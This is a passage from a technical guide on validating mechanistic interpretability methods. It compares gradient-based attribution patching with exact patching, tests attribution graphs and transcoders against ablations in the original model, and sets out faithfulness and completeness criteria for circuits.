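A node with strongly positive INT probably needs partners, so it makes sense to denoise it together with nodes that might supply its input or use its output. Strongly negative INT suggests that other nodes can substitute for the node. To look for them, one can ablate the node and measure which other effects grow. Repeating the measurement with a second kind of corrupted prompt shows how much of the interaction depends on the choice of corrupted prompt.

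Until researchers have done those experiments, they should not report a node's effect as a percentage of the behaviour. For example, L8H6's noising effect of 1.21 is 21% of the summed effects of the 26 circuit heads, 26% of their joint effect and 33% of the effect of noising all 144 heads.

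## Comparing approximate scores with exact patching

Exact patching results also show how far off the gradient-based scores are. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so a researcher can patch all of them and hardly needs an estimate. Finer nodes can be far more numerous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. At that scale, a researcher can only patch a sample of nodes and compare the results with their estimated scores.

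The estimate and the patch must use the same intervention, metric and token positions. A gradient taken on the clean run predicts the result of noising, so it should be compared with noising results rather than denoising results. When two inputs differ in length, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, copies activations only over the positions they share. An estimate that also counted the later positions would disagree with the patch simply because it covered more positions.

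### Size, sign and rank

Suppose four nodes have exact effects of 10, 3, 2 and 1. Three sets of estimates show what the usual correlations miss:

| Estimates | What is wrong | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | all half the true size | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6, −1, −2, −3 | three have the wrong sign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | the three smaller nodes are in reverse order | 0.92 | 0.20 |

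A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. The Pearson correlation also stays the same if all the approximate scores are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount, and one extreme node can dominate it. A study that reports effect sizes therefore needs to give the error in the units of the metric and how often the approximate score had the wrong sign.

A low rank correlation can also mislead, by understating how well two methods agree on the top heads. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads on the Mary and John task by attribution patching and by exact patching. The Kendall rank correlation was only 0.57, yet the two top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads. Most of the disagreement must have been over the order of heads outside the circuit.

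Averaging over all nodes can instead hide large errors at the nodes with the largest effects. When Pythia-410M, a small open model, completed factual statements, the median relative error over all its heads was about 4%. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, the average error was 69% of the range of exact effects. The second figure is the one that matters for a circuit, though the two have different denominators.

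### Nodes that the estimate misses

Patching only the highest-scoring nodes reveals false positives but misses important nodes whose scores are near zero. Kramár and colleagues describe two common ways an important node can get such a score.

Gradient-based scores can differ from exact patching because of saturation or cancellation. In saturation, an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the gradient for its query is close to zero, but swapping in the query from the other prompt may still move the attention elsewhere. In cancellation, a node's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other, so a small error in one can be a large error in the total. Suppose a node raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If an estimate gets the direct part right but puts the indirect part at −9.9, a 10% error, its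 total is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

In the Mary and John circuit, Zhang and Wang found that head L4H11, which helps detect the repeated name, had the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would have left it out.

The sample therefore has to include low-scoring nodes, but a small sample can only rule out widespread failure. If none of 64 randomly chosen neurons from a layer of 14,336 was missed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of missed neurons is still 4.6%, or about 650 neurons.

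Kramár and colleagues had a better test for this in 2024, which patches random subsets instead of single nodes:

1. Set aside the top-scoring nodes (1,024 of them in one example) for exact patching.
2. Draw many random subsets of the remaining nodes, including each node with a fixed probability, and noise each subset as a whole.
3. For each node, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If effects add, the difference estimates the node's own effect.
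4. Use a statistical test to find an upper limit, at 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect among the remaining nodes.

The method is efficient because every run provides evidence about every node. Its weakness is that it assumes effects add, which is false when patched nodes interact. Under a simple model of interaction, the resulting bias grows with the probability of including a node, so smaller subsets reduce the bias but require more runs.

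In the same paper, Kramár and colleagues introduced AtP\*, a version of attribution patching that recomputes attention weights exactly when it patches queries and keys, and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to disrupt cancellation. It found important nodes with less compute in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. But they evaluated only the ranking of nodes, so their results don't show whether the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

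### The leading term of the error

Let $a$ be a node's activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, and $M$ the metric as a function of that activation. Attribution patching keeps the first term of a Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang write the error, which is the exact effect minus the estimate, as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at the starting activation. The first term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes along the way.

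Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate gives their reliability score:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}.$$

If $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 2, the true change is $4 - 1 = 3$. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 1^2 = 1$, and adding it to the estimate gives exactly 3. The reliability score is $1/2 = 0.5$, which matches the error, since the error is half the size of the estimate. If $a$ moves from 1 to −1 instead, the true change is 0, the estimate is −4 and the correction is +4. The score is then 1, and the correction cancels the estimate completely.

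The correction is exact for a quadratic because a quadratic has no terms beyond second order. For L4H11, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, still far short of the exact patching value of 0.765. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the head but understated the error, which was 3.4 times the original estimate.

Zhang and Wang tested the limit on the remainder by estimating $L_3$ from three points along each patch. The limit held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The exceptions are consistent with the mathematics, because three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, but they show that the computed limit is not guaranteed to hold.

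The score flags most bad estimates but also gives many false alarms. On 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in approximate scores comes from the network downstream of the patched node, rather than from the adjacent nonlinearity that earlier corrections addressed. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function, $f''(z)$, and that the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ produced errors above 750%.

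For attention heads the conclusion is convincing, since a head's output enters the residual stream without passing through a nonlinear function of its own. For neurons it goes too far. The study also measured errors for the same kind of neuron before and after its activation function:

| Patched node | Model | Median error | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
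| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same effect on the output. The two cases share the same downstream network and differ only in the activation function, which probably causes most of the gap between 35.4% and 6.2%. By the chain rule, the effect of a neuron's own curvature on the metric is multiplied by the downstream gradient, but the paper's local formula leaves that factor out. This omission is another possible explanation for the weak correlation.

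The table supports estimating a neuron's effect from its value after the activation function. It also supports the advice of Kramár and colleagues to use gradients for small nodes and to consider ordinary patching for whole layers, where the changes are larger and the response is less linear.

### Accuracy and cost of the Hessian correction

A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into several steps and correct each one, which shrinks the limit on the remainder in proportion to the square of the number of steps. The errors below are averages over the five nodes with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects:

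| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual statements | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual statements | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual statements | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

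The correction works very well on some tasks but barely helps on factual statements. As in McCann's tests, integrating the gradient along one head's own path should reproduce its exact patching effect, up to integration error. On Gemma-2-2B's factual statements, ten integration steps left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 steps changed the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The similar errors from the two methods suggest that the estimate and the patch measured slightly different things, perhaps because they differed in positions, precision or averaging.

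Compute is a bigger obstacle. One correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and running the corrections on the models with 8 to 9 billion parameters took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang estimate integrated gradients for each head at about 25 GPU-days. But exact patching takes only one forward pass per node, and they had to run it on every head anyway to measure the errors.

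A version that needs less compute calculates one Hessian product for all nodes together and reads off each node's part, which includes the node's interactions with all the others. In the earlier example of $xy$, the clean-end gradient gives the correct effect of 1 for removing $x$ alone, but the shared product would change this to 0.5. Calculating a separate correction for each node avoids the problem but takes more compute than the patches it replaces.

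The reliability score takes as much compute as the correction, because calculating the score includes calculating the correction. Correcting a node that already has a score therefore takes no extra compute, so the score is useful mainly for deciding which nodes need several steps or an exact patch.

### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, save compute by patching only some nodes and using the errors in those nodes' approximate scores to adjust the other scores. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Patching those four would remove most of it, but they can't be identified from the scores alone because a large score does not mean a large error.

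Their method for a single prompt allows 256 exact patches per layer of MLP neurons. It uses 64 for a pilot sample, drawn equally from eight score levels, and then adds the median error in this sample to every unchecked estimate. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest scores.

This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, compared with spending the same time on the largest scores alone. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are 1% of a layer, the reduction was 14% to 18%. A common shift helps because errors in a layer tend to have the same sign. In about half of the cases on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of them did.

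The pilot has to cover all levels because the errors of top-scoring nodes poorly predict the errors of other nodes. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons and applied it to the rest, and the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

Even before any correction, the summed errors on Gemma-2-9B were only 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction matters more when adding up many small effects than when choosing a circuit.

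The timings also settle the question of cost for this kind of node. Per layer, on the Mary and John task:

| Method | Neurons patched or corrected | Seconds | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | none | 0.3 | 1.47% |
| Pilot sample and largest scores | 256 | 2.7 | 0.95% |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 256 | 169 | 1.31% |
| Exact patching | 14,336 | 125 | 0% |

Correcting 256 neurons with second derivatives took longer than patching the entire layer.

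Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a dataset does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues used 1,600 exact measurements from 50 earlier prompts to learn the typical error of individual heads in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Correcting for it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements, but raised it by 52% on the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements came disproportionately from prompts on which a head had a large score, and the head's errors there may not represent its errors on other prompts.

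### Agreement does not transfer between models

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in the same ways for both, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared attribution patching with exact patching on some of the layers:

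| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For π0.5, the swapped directions produced the worst failures. At four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were −0.05 or lower. Leaving out the swapped directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.25. A researcher who had validated the method on GR00T N1.7 would have had no warning of these failures. The good result on GR00T N1.7 is also little evidence about layers with low attribution scores, because Wulff and Cangelosi used those scores to choose which layers to patch.

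Changing the backward rules improves agreement but does not make it uniform. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 Mary and John prompts in eight models. RelP had the higher Pearson correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. These are some of them:

| Model and nodes | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
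| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The improvement on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models is large, but a few extreme nodes may account for much of it. Attribution patching is especially unreliable for GPT-2 small's first MLP, and a single outlier can greatly lower a Pearson correlation. RelP's agreement was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Because these results are all Pearson correlations, they don't show whether RelP's scores are the right size, and neither do its conservation rules.

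### A procedure

1. **Test the code on a handful of nodes.** Integrate the gradient along each node's own path with many steps. The result should match the exact patch, and if it doesn't, the comparison is not yet valid.
2. **Patch everything if that is affordable.** This is usually possible for heads and MLP blocks, and on a few prompts even for a layer of neurons.
3. **Otherwise, patch 32 to 64 nodes per layer, spread evenly over all levels of score.** In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, every pilot size from 16 to 128 reduced the error. Pilots of 32 or 64 did slightly better than 16, and 128 brought no consistent further gain. At least 10 to 15 prompts is a sensible minimum, since Zhang and Wang's estimates of how much their correction helped settled at about that number.
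4. **Patch the nodes that will enter the circuit, and those just below the cut-off.** Keep these results separate from the spread-out sample, because they do not represent the other nodes.
5. **Run the random-subset test** if the circuit is supposed to contain every important node.

The report should give the median signed error and the largest error, each in units of the metric, how often the approximate score had the wrong sign among nodes with sizeable effects, and both correlations. It should also include how many nodes and prompts the researcher patched and how the researcher chose them.

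No study has established a threshold for acceptable error, so whether the scores are accurate enough depends on their use. Scores are unfit for reporting effect sizes once their errors are comparable to the effects. They may still be good enough for choosing nodes, unless the sample includes a low-scoring node whose exact effect would have put it in the circuit. One such node in a sample of 64 suggests that there are many more outside the sample, and the remedy is to patch more nodes exactly. A new model, task or type of node requires a new sample.

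## Comparing an attribution graph with ablations in the original model

Exact patching can check a gradient-based score directly because both describe the original network. An attribution graph instead describes the local replacement model, so its edge weights can be exact for that model and still give wrong predictions about the original. The two models agree on one prompt but may respond differently to a change in an activation. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which they respond alike.

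Error nodes alone can make an ablation in the local replacement model give a different result from the same ablation in the original model. Suppose an MLP copies a signal of 1 from its input to its output, and its transcoder reproduces only 0.7 of it. The local replacement model adds a fixed error of 0.3, so its output is also 1 and the contributions add up to the output. Removing the signal lowers the original model's output to 0 but the replacement's only to 0.3, because the error term does not change.

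An experimenter who ablates the signal inside the replacement model will measure the drop of 0.7 that the graph predicts, but will not learn how the original model responds. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* ran all its interventions on a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so its results show how that model behaves, but not whether the original Gemma-3-4B would respond in the same way.

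*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares models of four sizes and finds no circuits of a certain type in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. That model's replacement model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain the missing circuits. That conclusion is too strong, because a transcoder can match the outputs while computing them in another way.

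### Changing a feature in the original model

Ablating a feature of a per-layer transcoder is simple. One runs the original model and subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder vector from the MLP's output at the feature's layer and token position. The rest of the MLP's output stays, including the part the transcoder does not reconstruct.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice. If the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the subtraction at layer 2 may already change the output of the MLP in layer 3, and the subtraction at layer 3 then changes it again. Constrained patching avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance, holding all the MLPs up to a chosen end layer at those values, and letting only the later layers respond.

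The choice of end layer affects the result because the held layers cannot respond. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Features for "Analytics" act mainly through acronym features in layers 13 and above. The graph therefore predicts that the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature will stay steady for end layers below 13 and shrink as the held range covers the acronym features. For their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range with the largest effect on the output, which makes a successful result more likely.

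Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes their reactions. But the transcoder does the recomputing, so the response within the range comes from the replacement model. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in *circuit-tracer*, with constrained patching as an option. Constrained patching is better for testing a graph against the original model.

### Effects on the output

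The simplest comparison sets a feature's influence score, which combines all its paths to the output, against the effect of ablating the feature. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence. Influence predicted the size of this change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

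This is good evidence for using influence to decide which nodes to prune. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because neither influence nor the KL divergence has a sign. A graph could do well on this test even if it showed a feature raising the correct answer's logit when the feature actually lowers it.

### Effects on later features

A more detailed test compares one feature's influence on another with how much ablating the first changes the second. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on the features in the graphs of 20 prompts. They held the MLPs fixed from the ablated feature's layer to two layers above it, froze attention, and measured the change in each later feature relative to its original activation. The average Spearman rank correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. In the three example graphs they plot, few pairs of features had high influence but no effect, or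 low influence but a large effect.

Some of that agreement is nearly automatic, since frozen attention leaves direct effects little room to differ from the edge weights. *DifFRACT* applied a stricter version to image generators by letting the original model run normally after the ablation, with its attention free to change. The procedure for each of its 86 graphs was:

1. Rank the features by their total influence on other features and keep the top 30.
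2. Ablate one of them in the original model, at the position where it appears in the graph.
3. Measure the absolute change in the preactivation of each of the other 29.
4. Repeat for all 30 features, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, and correlate the changes with the influences.

Within one pass through the network, only the earlier feature of a pair can affect the later one, so at most half of the 870 pairs can show an effect. *DifFRACT* drops pairs in which both the influence and the change are practically zero. The results for FLUX.1 schnell were:

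| Targets | Mean Spearman | Range | Mean Pearson | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream (51) | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.77 | 0.61–0.91 |
| Text stream (35) | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 | 0.74 | 0.37–0.93 |

The Pearson correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation because a few pairs with high influence dominate it, and the graphs predict those pairs well. The Spearman correlation gives every pair equal weight. Among pairs with low or moderate influence, those with the same predicted influence can have measured effects that differ by a factor of ten or more, especially in the text stream. These graphs are therefore more reliable for finding the strongest connections than for ranking the others.

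Differences in units may lower both correlations. Influence is a share of a feature's input, whereas the measured effect is an absolute change in preactivation. A feature with large inputs can change a lot even if the source supplies only a small share of them. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing by the original activation.

A small conservation residual is a poor guide to how well a graph predicts ablations. The text-stream graphs did worse here despite having smaller residuals and smaller error shares. The other two image generators had median residuals three to seven times as large as FLUX.1 schnell's, but their median Spearman correlations were only moderately lower, at 0.64 for FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium, compared with 0.69 for FLUX.1 schnell.

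On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 doubled the number of nodes left after pruning but raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.691.

Influence is unsigned, so the sign of an effect needs a separate check. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested this by adding a small vector along a source feature's decoder direction and recording whether the target's preactivation rose or fell. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge weight almost 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The test covered only the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph, which are the least likely to have the wrong sign.

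### Comparing both models layer by layer

A third test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare all later activations. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at one token position by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector, or perturbing an earlier feature. They froze attention in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run, which left one vector of changes per model.

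One layer after the intervention, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. These two numbers fit together. If the replacement's change is $r$ times as long as the original's and their cosine similarity is $c$, the error relative to the original's squared length is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this gives 0.4, so the replacement model probably got the size of the change about right at that point and erred in its direction. With $r = 2$ and the same $c$, the error would be 1.8.

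The discrepancies grew with each layer. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes diverged so much that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect "catastrophically detrimental", and larger transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. The original model rescales the residual stream after a perturbation, which can limit the perturbation's size, while the replacement model keeps dividing by the value from before the perturbation.

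Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their error was lower one layer after the intervention, but for the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster over several layers.

These results are less favourable than the same paper's successful case studies suggest. The case studies usually perturb a group of related features and check only whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction. A graph can pass that test even if it gets the sizes of individual effects badly wrong. For edges that span many layers, only the direction of a predicted effect deserves much trust unless someone has measured the size.

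### Ablation, steering and strength

Ablation sets a feature to zero, while steering sets it to some other value. Ameisen and colleagues mostly steer, typically by reversing the feature's sign, because ablation often has too little effect to change the output. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for "say _A" made little difference, and they had to multiply it by −5 to see an effect. They think this is partly because their features capture only part of the mechanisms.

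If the model responded linearly, reversing a feature would have twice the effect of ablating it, since its activation would move from $a$ to $-a$ instead of to 0. Large interventions often have nonlinear effects and can push the model into states that no prompt would produce. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would change, but not the new answer.

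An ablation can also switch on features that the graph omits because they were inactive on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studied this in sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Most ablations changed which features the next layer kept, and the added or dropped features accounted for most of the total change. Scaling a feature to 0.9 of its value instead of ablating it added or dropped few features, and the graph's errors were small.

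A graph that predicts the effect of a 10% change well may fail on a full ablation. Researchers can check for this by running the intervention at several strengths, such as 0.9, 0.5, 0 and −1 times the original activation, and reporting where the effect stops being proportional to the size of the change. *FlyHack* (2026) found a similar limit in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Attribution scores ranked the important connections highly regardless of the baseline, but the scores' sizes were meaningful only for the intervention that matched the baseline.

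### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention in both the graph and the test hides any effect that works by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally".

Small transformers predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt" with an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. A head in an earlier layer first stores, at the position of "Sally", the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copies it to the output.

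The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on this prompt has edges from "Sally" features to features that promote saying "Sally". These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the model chose that name. If someone removed the record of "Aunt" while holding attention fixed, the head would still attend to "Sally", and the record would wrongly appear irrelevant.

Attribution graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku picks option B as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" but omits how the model determines that 1945 is correct. Further interventions showed that three "correct answer" features are crucial, probably because they direct attention to the right option.

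The practical solution is to run each ablation twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free. The frozen run tests the graph's edges, and the difference between the runs measures what the graph leaves out by freezing attention. If the difference is large, the graph is missing an important part of the mechanism, even if it predicts the frozen run well.

### Transcoders that compute the same thing differently

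The tests would matter less if an accurate transcoder always shared the original's mechanism, but toy models show that it need not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The network treats every input separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values:

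$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On ordinary random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced all three outputs at once. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

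The shortcut gives the right output on the repeated example but responds incorrectly when an input changes. Suppose the extra feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and is the only active feature. It equals 1 on the repeated example, so all three outputs are 1. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.5 lowers only the first output of the original network. In the transcoder, it lowers the feature to 0.5, which lowers all three outputs.

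Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the MLP's outputs and its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the inputs. This removed the extra feature in the toy model, though some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where neurons represent many overlapping things. He also notes that matching the model layer by layer limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, just as two sorting programs that agree after every step are probably the same program.

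Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard because an early feature can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A LessWrong post on the same work reports that the cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly but used no features in the second. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps.

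The shortcut arises because the training penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. One feature with nine decoder vectors of length 1 has a joint length of 3, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9.

Ablating one of the lookup features might not expose the error. In the original network, removing what the feature writes to the first layer's output deletes the XOR results, so the second layer no longer produces a "true" answer. The transcoder's answer also disappears, because the same feature wrote it. The test has to delete only the intermediate XOR results and leave the feature's direct contribution to the answer. The transcoder then predicts no change in the answer, but the original network's answer changes. The LessWrong post recommends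 ablating the link between layers in this way.

The post's evidence from language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the two designs gave different explanations of how the model recites the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contained general features for present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the predicted word from "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence, and shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorization. The suppression results favour the per-layer explanation, but according to the post, nobody knows the true mechanism.

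Replications in other models give the method qualified support. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers at five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirms that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure, but also reports hints that they break mechanisms down differently from other methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that they correspond closely to parts of the original model. It also found that a replacement model can reconstruct individual MLPs well without matching the original model as a whole.

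### Can interventions identify the mechanism?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that tests cannot show which of two mechanisms a model uses if both give the same output in every test. A transcoder could then pass every test even if its features correspond to nothing in the original model.

One response to the objection that a transcoder may misrepresent the model's computation is that a good intervention measures its effect in the original model. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph showed a "Texas" feature leading to "Austin". They replaced that feature with one for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento". A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model. Šekrst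 and Geld conclude that this check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features being changed still come from the transcoder.

In the Dallas experiment, inserting California shows that later layers can use a signal for the state, but the model might still normally reach "Austin" by another route. Suppressing Texas is better evidence that the model was relying on the Texas signal, although the suppressed vector may carry other information too.

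In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader cares about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the post's authors replies that two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still work differently, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Comparing their outputs could not tell the programs apart, but changing a running total halfway through could. Interventions on intermediate steps therefore narrow the possibilities further than new inputs alone, as long as the experimenter can find the steps to change.

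Networks with a known mechanism allow a direct comparison. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a transformer in which each MLP's output is a sum of known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder recovered these vectors better than the sparse autoencoder did, with an average cosine similarity to them that was 52.6% higher. This result does not show that transcoders would recover the true parts of a model trained without this constraint.

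## Testing the whole circuit by ablating everything else

The ablations described so far change one node or feature, or a small group, at a time. But proposing a circuit also implies that its parts can together do the task without the rest of the network. Ablating everything outside the circuit at once tests this directly, by showing how much of the behaviour survives.

### Three criteria and four tests

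Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when the parts in $S$ work normally and every other part has an ablated value. If $M$ is the whole model and $C$ the circuit, then $F(C)$ is the result of keeping only the circuit, and $F(M \setminus C)$ is the result of removing only the circuit. Wang and colleagues use three criteria:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Circuit completeness, as defined earlier: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
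- Minimality: for every part $v$ of the circuit there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The set $K$ in the minimality formula allows for backups: one removes them first, then measures what $v$ adds.

Four tests correspond to these criteria. Keeping only the circuit measures faithfulness. Removing only the circuit shows whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Removing the circuit's parts one at a time shows whether any are unnecessary. Repeating the tests on random circuits of the same size shows how much of a score comes from size alone.

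When Wang and colleagues kept only their circuit's 26 heads intact, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Completeness gaps were small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a greedy search that built $K$ one node at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test with a score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is easy to achieve, particularly because the researcher may pick a different $K$ for each head.

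### How the scores constrain one another

Faithfulness and completeness are not independent findings, because the criteria overlap. If $K$ is empty, the completeness gap is $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is the faithfulness gap, so a circuit's worst completeness gap is at least as large as its faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the completeness gap is $|F(\varnothing) - F(M \setminus C)|$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. This gap is zero when removing the circuit changes $F$ by the same amount as removing everything. Completeness therefore includes both the keep-only and the remove-only test, as well as the cases where only part of the circuit is removed.

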